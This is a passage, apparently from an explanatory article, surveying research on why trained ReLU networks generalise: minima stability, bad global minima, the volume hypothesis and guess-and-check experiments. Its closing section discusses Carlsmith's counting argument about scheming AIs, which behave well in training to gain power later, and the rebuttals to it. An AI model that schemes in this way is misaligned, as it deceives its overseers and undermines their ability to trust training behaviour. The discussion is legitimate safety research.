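With one input coordinate, $|w_k||v_k|$ is the size of the slope change at a kink, so a larger step size forces the graph to bend less. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry proved a result of this kind in 2021 for zero-loss networks with one input coordinate. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extended it to several coordinates. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed the zero-loss requirement. Its bound has the same leading term, 1/α − 1/2, plus terms that grow with the label noise and the network's distance from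 the true function.

The factor $\gamma_k$ can make the limit much looser near the edge of the data. If many training inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], $\gamma_k$ is about 0.14 for a kink in the middle but can be as low as 0.00017 for a kink at 0.9, where a neuron facing right is active on only 5% of the data. With a step size of 0.1, slope changes in the middle can total at most about 68, while those near 0.9 can total about 55,000.

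Gradient descent could stay at the five-neuron sawtooth with slope five million only if the step size were below about 0.0000006. This limit gets smaller as training points are added. A network that exceeds 9999 on 99% of the interval must exceed it on at least 98% of the middle half. If the true function lies between −1 and 1, has a slope of at most 1 and is sampled at N evenly spaced points, the slope changes in that half must add up to about $4{,}900\,(N-1)^2$. Each slope change there has a $\gamma_k$ of at least about 0.02. For large N, gradient descent can therefore stay at such a network only if the step size is at most about $0.01/(N-1)^2$, which is about $10^{-8}$ for 1,000 points.

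Stability also guarantees accuracy away from the edges when the labels are noiseless. With a step size of 0.1, a stable network's slope changes on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 add up to at most about 490. By the error bound for limited slope changes, a stable zero-loss network trained on 1,001 evenly spaced points is within about 0.5 of the true function on that interval, and one trained on 10,001 points is within about 0.05.

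If the labels are noisy, gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle at any zero-loss network, good or bad, once $N$ is large enough. Qiao and colleagues prove that it can settle at one only if the step size shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $1/N^2$, however many neurons there are. If it settles with a fixed step size at a network whose training error is below the noise level, the mean squared distance from the true function shrinks at a rate of about $N^{-4/5}$ strictly inside the range of the data. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a faster rate on this class of functions. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a low training error, though it did in their experiments.

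Stability restricts where training can settle, but it doesn't guarantee that training settles. In experiments with large step sizes, the largest eigenvalue often rises to about 2/α and then hovers there, a regime known as the edge of stability. The limit on slope changes applies to any zero-loss network whose largest eigenvalue is at most 2/α, even if the weights are still moving.

### Neurons that are off at every training point

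A neuron that is off at all N training inputs has $\gamma_k=0$. It contributes nothing to the loss, the gradient or the Hessian, so stability places no limit on its weights. In the two-point example, we can add a right-facing neuron with its kink just above 0.5 and a left-facing one with its kink just below −0.5. These neurons can make the network wrong by any amount on almost half of [−1, 1] without changing its stability.

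With two input coordinates, the same trick works on almost the whole square. Let the true function be $f^*(p,q)=p$ and the training inputs (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), and consider

$$f_T(p,q)=-1+\max(0,\,p+1)+\max(0,\,Tq-1)-\max(0,\,-Tq-1).$$

The last two neurons are off wherever $|q|\le1/T$, which includes both training inputs. The training loss is zero and the largest eigenvalue is about 3.1 for every T, so the network is stable for any step size up to about 0.6. With T = 2,000,000, its output exceeds 9999 in absolute value on more than 99% of the square. A stable zero-loss network can therefore generalise arbitrarily badly.

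Gradient descent does not create such neurons. It never moves a neuron that is off at every training point, so the value T = 2,000,000 would have to be present at the start. Modest starting weights protect against this, as they do for the free direction in the output layer.

Such neurons affect the network's output only on inputs outside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If each input has one coordinate, these are the inputs beyond the outermost training points. If there are at most as many training points as coordinates, the convex hull has no volume, and almost every new input lies outside it.

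### Neurons that fire on few inputs

Neurons that are on at only a few training points are nearly as unrestricted. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies them for inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A neuron whose kink lies a small distance δ inside the surface is on only in a thin cap, and its factor γ is about $\delta^{d+2}$, up to a constant. To reach a height of 1 in the cap, the neuron needs a slope of 1/δ, so it uses up about $\delta^{d+1}$ of the allowance 1/α − 1/2. With d = 10 and δ = 0.1, that is about $10^{-11}$. The ball has room for roughly $\delta^{-(d-1)/2}$ caps that don't overlap, here about 30,000, and a network's output can be positive or negative in each one independently.

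These caps lie close to the surface, but so does most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume.

Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between risk and training loss still shrinks for stable networks as N grows, at least about as fast as $N^{-1/(2d+2)}$. They also show that for the worst data distributions, the gap cannot shrink faster than order $N^{-2/(d+1)}$. At this faster rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data with ten coordinates and more than $10^{15}$ times as much with 100. With a penalty on the weights, the rate is about $N^{-1/4}$, so 16 times as much data roughly halves the gap for any number of coordinates. The guarantee for stable networks also weakens as the network's largest output on the ball grows, so it does not by itself rule out enormous outputs.

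Liang and colleagues then checked whether gradient descent produces such neurons. They trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 ten-dimensional points whose labels were a linear function plus noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight penalty, each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the data by the end of training but kept large weights. The mean squared error was 1.105, roughly the variance of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight penalty, all the neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in both step size and weight penalty, so they do not isolate the effect of either.

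Liang and colleagues report the first network's error of 1.105 for the training inputs, so it shows that the network had memorised the noise. This differs from the error of a sawtooth, because a perfect fit to noiseless labels would make this measure zero. However, the experiment does show that gradient descent with a large step size can use neurons that respond to only a few inputs, which stability controls least.

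### The effect of the data's shape

How easily a neuron can isolate a few training points depends on where those points lie. In a follow-up, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, consider inputs on the surface of a sphere, where a thin cap can cut off any single point. They prove that N neurons or fewer can then fit any labels with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at most

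$$1+\frac{D^2+2}{N},$$

where D bounds the size of the labels. For 100 points with labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.03, so the network is stable for every step size up to about 1.9. Stability places almost no restriction on memorisation here.

If the inputs instead lie on a few low-dimensional pieces, such as lines or planes, a neuron's kink can cut each piece in only a limited number of ways. The guaranteed rate is then about $N^{-1/(2m+4)}$, where m is the dimension of the pieces, however many coordinates the inputs have. Liang and colleagues trained networks in the same way on noisy labels for two sets of inputs with 50 coordinates. When the inputs lay on a sphere, the network fitted the noise, and its mean squared distance from the true function was 1.02, compared with 0.07 when they lay on a union of 20 lines. They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with the same number of random Gaussian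 inputs, using the same true function. The network quickly fitted the noisy labels of the Gaussian inputs but went tens of thousands of steps without fitting those of the images.

This may be part of the reason networks trained on real images do better than the worst-case rates suggest. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) adds that, even if neurons can isolate a group of examples, instability at large step sizes acts on that group mainly when its combined gradient forms a lasting direction close to the stability limit.

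### Are the flattest networks good?

A stable network only has to be flat enough for the step size. A stronger hypothesis is that the flattest zero-loss networks generalise well. Flatness here usually means that the Hessian has a small trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). Rescaling neurons can make a good network sharp or a bad one flatter, because it changes the trace without changing the function.

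Vardhan and colleagues prove that, in their Gaussian setting, the poorly aligned zero-loss networks described earlier have a trace at least about $\sqrt N$ times the minimum, even after the best rescaling. If the label noise is low and the network can approximate the true function well, every zero-loss network whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises.

The result depends on the data. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studies inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or 1, with the product of the first two coordinates as the label. In its construction, a network that memorises the training set and one that has learned the rule can have exactly the same trace, although the second has smaller weights. The paper concludes that flatness can speed up the move from memorising to generalising but cannot cause it. Vardhan and colleagues discuss a similar,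 earlier counterexample and attribute it to the discrete inputs, because the coincidences it relies on are very unlikely with Gaussian inputs. They do not prove that gradient descent finds the flattest networks in their setting.

### Starting from a bad network

In the two-point example, gradient descent from a bad start ended at a bad network, with the same loss curve as from a good start. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found a milder version of this in large image-recognition networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They first trained a network on several copies of each training image, with some pixels blacked out and every label random. They then trained it from the resulting weights on the original images with the correct labels.

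ResNet18, an 18-layer network, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR10 both from random weights and from weights fitted to random labels. Its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random weights but only 56.0% from the fitted ones. The table gives the test accuracy for several ways of training on the correct labels.

| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
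| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and a weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, and momentum adds a fraction of the previous steps to each new one. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case, so it does not reflect the large difference in the first row.

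Plain SGD stayed close to the bad start. It moved the weights by about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. With all three additions, SGD moved the weights from the bad start by 12.4 times their final length. Part of this increase may come from smaller final weights, because the distance is divided by their length.

The two-point example shows how a weight penalty can remove the influence of a bad start. The loss has no gradient along the free direction, so the penalty shrinks the weights' component in that direction a little at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and the penalty strength that Liu and colleagues used for CIFAR10, 0.0005, reducing the component from 2,000,000 to 1 takes about 290,000 steps. Momentum would not remove this component, because a sum of gradients is also perpendicular to the free direction. But momentum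 closed almost the whole gap in ResNet18, so this example cannot fully explain these results, and Liu and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

An accuracy of 56% on ten categories is poor but still above the 10% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues had produced worse networks two years earlier by training on correctly labelled images together with a set of deliberately mislabelled ones. The resulting networks fitted the correctly labelled images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on test images ranged from good to no better than guessing, depending on the size and weight of the mislabelled set. In a small network trained on MNIST, the bad solutions had much larger Hessian eigenvalues than the good ones.

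Wu and colleagues never reached bad solutions from random starting weights. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 from four distributions of starting weights, six times each, without data augmentation or weight penalties. Training accuracy was 100%, and the average test accuracy for each distribution was between 79% and 85%. On MNIST, full gradient descent was at most about 1.5 percentage points less accurate on test images than SGD, so the randomness of SGD cannot account for most of the difference between good and bad solutions. They conjecture that training reaches good minima from a far larger volume of starting weights than it does bad ones. Their evidence is indirect, because they estimated these volumes from the Hessian at the minima rather than measuring them.

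## How common are bad networks among those with zero loss?

Training from random weights might reach good networks simply because bad ones are rare among those with zero loss. How rare they are depends on the probability distribution of the weights. In the two-point example, nearly all zero-loss networks are good under one ordinary distribution and bad under another.

### Two ways of drawing the weights

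Keep the two hidden neurons fixed, so that the zero-loss settings form the line $(1,0,-1)+t\,(1,-2,-0.5)$. Draw the two output weights and the output bias independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the draws whose training loss is below a tiny threshold. As the threshold shrinks to zero, the surviving draws settle onto the line. A setting's probability density depends only on the squared length of its weight vector, which is

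$$2+3t+5.25\,t^2=5.25\Big(t+\frac27\Big)^2+\frac{11}{7}.$$

So t has a Gaussian distribution with mean −2/7 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{5.25}$, or about 0.44. The average risk is about 0.02. The network's largest error on the interval is |t|/2, which exceeds 1 in about one fit in 23,000. The probability that t is 2,000,000 or more is below $e^{-10^{13}}$.

If we instead draw the three weights uniformly from a ball of radius R, the zero-loss settings inside the ball form a segment of the line, centred at t = −2/7, and every point on the segment is equally likely. The segment gets longer as R grows.

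| Distribution of the weights | Average risk of the fits | Fits with an error above 1 somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.02 | 0.004% |
| Uniform in a ball of radius 2 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Uniform in a ball of radius 10 | 0.53 | 54% |
| Uniform in a ball of radius 100 | 53 | 95% |
| Uniform in a ball of radius 1,000 | 5,300 | 99.5% |

With a radius of one billion, |t| is above 2,000,000 for 99.5% of the fits, so each of those fits exceeds 9999 in absolute value on more than 99% of the interval. This happens because the weights are large rather than because of the distribution's shape, since a Gaussian with a huge standard deviation has the same effect. There is no uniform distribution over the whole line, because the line is infinitely long, so the share of bad networks among all zero-loss networks is undefined until someone chooses a distribution.

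### The typical fit with a fixed hidden layer

The Gaussian calculation works for any fixed hidden layer that can fit the data. Collect the outputs of the neurons at an input x, together with a 1 for the output bias, in the vector $\varphi(x)=(h_1(x),\dots,h_n(x),1)$. If the output weights and bias are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a random zero-loss network has the form

$$f=f_{\text{min}}+\sigma\,r.$$

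Here $f_{\text{min}}$ is the fit with the smallest output weights, and $r$ is a random function that is zero at every training point. At any other input $x$, $r(x)$ has mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the distance from $\varphi(x)$ to the nearest linear combination of $\varphi(x_1),\dots,\varphi(x_N)$. In the two-point example, this distance is $|0.5-|x||/\sqrt{5.25}$.

The effect of the number of neurons, $n$, depends on σ. Adding neurons of the same kind makes the vectors $\varphi(x)$ longer, so if σ stays fixed, the random part grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. A network with a million neurons is then typically 100 times as far from $f_{\text{min}}$ as one with 100. Setting σ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as is usual, cancels this growth, so the typical fit gets no worse as neurons are added.

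More data shrinks the random part. Suppose the input has one coordinate, neighbouring training points are a distance $h$ apart, and many neurons have kinks spread evenly over the interval. The random part is then roughly proportional to $h^{3/2}$, so halving $h$ divides it by about 2.8. With enough noiseless data and moderate weights, a typical zero-loss network of this kind is close to the true function, although arbitrarily tall sawtooth networks also fit the same data.

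Gradient descent on the output layer, started from the same Gaussian distribution, ends at exactly the same distribution of networks, because the part of the starting function that it doesn't change is σr. Training's only advantage over random drawing in this setting is therefore speed. It can have other advantages if it starts from smaller weights or also changes the hidden layer.

### Guess and check

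Guess and check draws all the weights at random until a draw fits the training data. The resulting network has the same distribution as a single draw conditioned on fitting the data, so the method shows what a typical fit is like without any influence from gradient descent.

The procedure is very slow. In the two-point example with Gaussian weights, getting both outputs within 0.1 of their labels takes about 400 draws on average, and getting them within 0.01 takes about 40,000. Each further training point multiplies the number of draws needed. Experiments therefore use very few examples and test classification, where only the category has to be right. Even so, a classifier that chose between two categories by coin toss would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion.

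The volume hypothesis is that networks which generalise well fill most of the zero-loss region, so almost any method of fitting the data will find one. It contradicts the remark by Neyshabur and colleagues that the vast majority of minima would overfit horribly. "Volume" here means probability under a chosen distribution of weights, as in the table above.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the hypothesis cannot be a basic explanation, because the training set alone does not determine which networks generalise well. They regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Many weight settings compute the same simple function, so random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. Randomly chosen networks that fit the training data then generalise well if the true function is also simple.

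### Experiments with a few dozen images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022). They compared guess and check with SGD on small image-classification tasks. Once they adjusted for the size of the weights, networks with similar training loss had similar test errors whichever method found them. They concluded that good generalisation comes mainly from the network's architecture and only secondarily from the implicit bias of SGD.

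Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. With such weights, the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary between the categories, so SGD practically stops while the boundary is still close to some of the images.

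Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 versions of LeNet on 16 images to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart. LeNet is a small image-recognition network with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved test accuracy in almost every case, even though these networks already classified all the training images correctly.

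Wider networks made SGD more accurate but left guess and check about the same. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess and check too, but Peleg and Hein showed that this result depends on how one adjusts the loss for the size of the weights, and that the trend reverses with a different adjustment. Extra layers made guess and check less accurate and did not help SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They used at most 32 training images and do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

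These results are evidence that typical fits are worse than trained ones when data is scarce. They are not evidence that typical fits are terrible, because an accuracy of 83% is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Peleg and Hein's setting also leaves out the effect of weight scale, which made most fits bad in the two-point example. Their networks have no biases, so multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number doesn't change any predicted category, and the scale of the weights has no effect on guess and check. In regression, the labels fix the size of the outputs at the training points, but larger weights make the outputs elsewhere larger. The experiments' results on width and depth are therefore only indirect evidence about shallow ReLU regression.

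### When a small network could have produced the labels

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that guess and check generalises well if a sufficiently small network could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a single randomly drawn network computes the true classifier exactly. The core of the proof has three steps.

1. A draw that computes the true classifier fits any training set, so guess and check needs at most 1/p draws on average. It effectively picks from a list of about 1/p networks drawn without looking at the data.
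2. A network with an error rate above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le e^{-\varepsilon N}$.
3. The probability that any network on the list is this bad and still fits the data is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon N}/p$. This becomes small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

After accounting for the random length of the list, Buzaglo and colleagues obtain an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

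$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Their bound on p counts how many weights have to take particular values. Suppose every weight is drawn uniformly from Q values, one of which is zero, and a shallow network with m neurons and no biases computes the true classifier. A wider network with n neurons computes it too if m of its neurons copy the small network and the other n − m have output weights of zero. The input weights of the unused neurons can then be anything. This fixes only dm input weights and n output weights, so

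$$p\ge Q^{-(dm+n)}.$$

For example, take d = 10, m = 5, n = 1,000 and Q = 4. The large network has 11,000 weights, but only 1,050 of them have to take particular values. The theorem requires about 14,700 examples for an error rate below 10% with 95% probability, whereas a bound that counted all the weights would require about 150,000.

The argument also works for regression if an output counts as wrong when its error exceeds a tolerance. But the theorem doesn't cover networks with at least as many neurons as training points, because the term n ln Q alone requires N to be more than 1.38 times n for any error rate below one half. The result of Madhow and Wang, described at the beginning, has a similar restriction. Limiting the weights to Q values also rules out errors of unlimited size.

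Buzaglo and colleagues extend the result to continuous weights for shallow classifiers with leaky ReLU neurons. They assume that no training input lies too close to a kink of the small network or to the border between its two categories. These networks differ from the ones considered here only in their activation and their lack of biases, but the task is still classification, and the required number of examples again includes a term that grows with n.

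We usually don't know whether a small enough network exists. For ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the actual test error of about 30% if a network with about 241,000 weights could produce the labels, but they note that they cannot check whether such a network exists.

### Opposite effects of width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check can fail completely as the width grows. They study matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from N measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The unknown matrix has low rank, so a few of its rows determine all the others. The learned matrix is a product of weight matrices, possibly with an activation function between them. The depth is the number of weight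 matrices, and the width n is the size of the inner ones.

The first theorem covers activation functions with σ(−a) = −σ(a), including the linear function σ(a) = a. As the width grows, the probability that a random fit generalises well approaches that of a single random draw made without using the measurements. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

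The reason is that the entries of a very wide random product are almost independent Gaussian numbers. The part of such a matrix that the measurements determine is then independent of the rest, so fitting them provides no information about the rest. Gradient descent, by contrast, recovers the true matrix with high probability if there are two linear layers, the starting weights are small and the measurements satisfy a standard condition, according to an earlier theorem that Alexander and colleagues cite. Alexander and colleagues were the first to prove that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

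Their second theorem shows that depth has the opposite effect. It assumes a linear activation, a true matrix of rank one, and weights rescaled to keep their product at a fixed size. Under these assumptions, the probability that a random fit generalises badly is at most a constant divided by the depth. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, like the true matrix, so the measurements only have to determine the remaining details.

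In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check did worse with wider networks and better with deeper ones. Peleg and Hein had found that depth makes random fits worse, but the labels in their tasks did not come from a rank-one matrix. Depth seems to help only when it makes random networks more like the true function.

Neither theorem applies to ReLU. For an activation with σ(−a) = −σ(a), the outputs of a wide random network at two perpendicular inputs are uncorrelated. For a wide, shallow, random ReLU network without biases, the correlation at two perpendicular inputs of equal length is 1/π, or about 0.32, so fitting one input gives some information about the output at the other. Alexander and colleagues found the same trends with leaky ReLU, but ordinary ReLU produced so many zeros that guess and check took too long.

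Even in the first theorem, "no better than chance" is much milder than "arbitrarily bad". The random fits have weights of ordinary size, so their errors are of ordinary size too.

### More data brings typical fits closer to trained ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached a more favourable conclusion about random fits. They adapted methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many classification and regression models most of the low-loss region performed about as well as carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. Because it includes regression models, this study is more relevant to the claim about ReLU networks than the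 classification experiments are, but its results are for low loss rather than zero loss.

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. To study training set sizes in between, they used networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1. The smallest network had one convolutional layer, a layer of 64 ReLU neurons and an output layer, with 75,958 weights in all. There are finitely many such networks, so the share of fits with a given test accuracy is well defined.

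Checking $2^{75{,}958}$ networks one by one is impossible. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It changes a few weights at a time and is more likely to accept a change if the resulting combination has a lower estimate. After each step, it raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes it less likely to stay there. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it continues but raises the estimates by smaller amounts. Some runs took almost four weeks.

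The table shows the test accuracy of the smallest network on MNIST, which has ten categories. The figure for random fits is the most common accuracy among networks that classify every training image correctly.

| Training images | Random fits | Gradient descent | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

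The difference also shrank for two larger networks and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. With more training images, the accuracies of random fits became more concentrated around their most common value. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of gradient descent matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

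The trend depends on how the advantage is measured, though. In the table, random fits make about 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 images and about 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grows by this measure. But for the same network on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from about 1.7 to 1.4.

Every weight in these experiments has the same size, so they cannot include anything like a sawtooth of unlimited height. They show that when the weights are bounded, the typical fit improves as training points are added. This agrees with the formula for a fixed hidden layer, where the random part also shrinks with more data.

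### What can be proved for linear classifiers

*How abundant are good interpolators?* proves what a typical fit is like in a simpler model, a classifier with no hidden neurons that predicts a category from the sign of θ·x, where θ is a d-dimensional vector of length 1. The paper considers the uniform distribution over all θ that classify N noisy training points correctly. When N/d is small enough and d is large, nearly all of these θ have almost the same overlap, θ·θ*, with the true direction θ*.

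This overlap is low when data is scarce. In high dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, and a few training points leave most of these directions possible. When the inputs are Gaussian and centred at zero, as in one of the two data models, a classifier with an overlap of 0.1 disagrees with the one based on θ* on about 47% of inputs, so it is hardly better than guessing.

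The paper compares these typical fits with those found by two efficient algorithms, gradient descent and a convex optimisation method, in simulations with 3,000 input coordinates and up to 3,000 training points. Both algorithms came closer to the true direction than the typical fit at every tested value of N/d. In this setting, all but an exponentially small share of the fits are worse than the ones these algorithms find. The algorithms' advantage shrinks as N/d grows, because the fits can differ less when there is more data.

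Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had earlier concluded that good fits are abundant. *How abundant are good interpolators?* attributes the disagreement to one of their assumptions, which holds only if the distance between the two categories grows with the number of coordinates. When the categories are far apart, a typical fit is good.

The model differs greatly from shallow ReLU regression because it has no kinks, a weight vector of fixed length and noisy labels. But it shows that almost all fits can perform alike while training reliably finds an exception.

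### Volumes around individual networks

The volume hypothesis is about the whole zero-loss region, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measure the region around individual trained networks. Starting from each network's weights, they move in 500 random directions until the training loss exceeds a threshold, then estimate a volume from the distances.

Researchers produced bad networks by adding mislabelled images to the training set. These networks also fit the correctly labelled images but generalise worse. The regions around them were generally much smaller than those around normally trained networks. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the original set was enough to make a noticeable difference. These results support the idea that training misses such networks because they occupy little volume.

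Some very good networks also occupy little volume. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST. All of them fit the 1% sample, but those trained on more data are far more accurate on test images. When the loss is computed on the 1% sample alone, the regions around these more accurate networks are much smaller. With a small training set, the largest regions surround networks that are better than the deliberately damaged ones but much worse than the best networks that fit the sample. Adding data shrinks the large regions faster than the small ones, so the more accurate networks occupy relatively more volume.

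These measurements do not give the share of good networks among all networks that fit the training data. Many small regions can have a larger total volume than a few big ones, and Fan and colleagues suggest this is why training did not find the largest regions in two tasks. Their method also covers only weights that can be reached from the trained network along a straight line on which the loss stays low.

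### From "many bad solutions exist" to "training will find one"

A similar inference appears in a dispute about the goals of future AI systems. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a counting argument about schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that many different goals could motivate a schemer, whereas a system that behaves well for other reasons needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" schemers that do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight.

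Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, practically all the functions that fit the training data are wrong on most other problems, yet the trained network generalised. They also cite networks that other researchers had trained to do badly on unseen data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a two-category test, while ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. Bad solutions therefore exist close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but it doesn't lead to them. Belrose and Pope blame the error in the counting argument on the principle of indifference, which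 assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no other information.

In the main reply in the comments, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others argue that one should count weight settings or programs instead of functions. A simple function leaves more of the weights or program code free to vary, so more weight settings or programs produce it. An argument based on this count does not predict overfitting, but it could still favour schemers if their goals are simpler to specify. The MNIST results partly support this reply. If all functions that fit 30 training images were equally likely, accuracy on new images would be about 10%, but random weights that fit them typically reach 28.5%. However, gradient descent reaches 58.7%, so counting weight settings does not predict the result of training either.

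*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord. One commenter objects that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of goals under almost any reasonable way of counting. The author replies that selection can make a rare property common. In the author's example, most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs. The overfitting example supports Belrose and Pope's objection to counting possibilities without knowing how training chooses among them, but it does not show that training disfavours schemers, because a schemer would also behave well on new examples from the training distribution.
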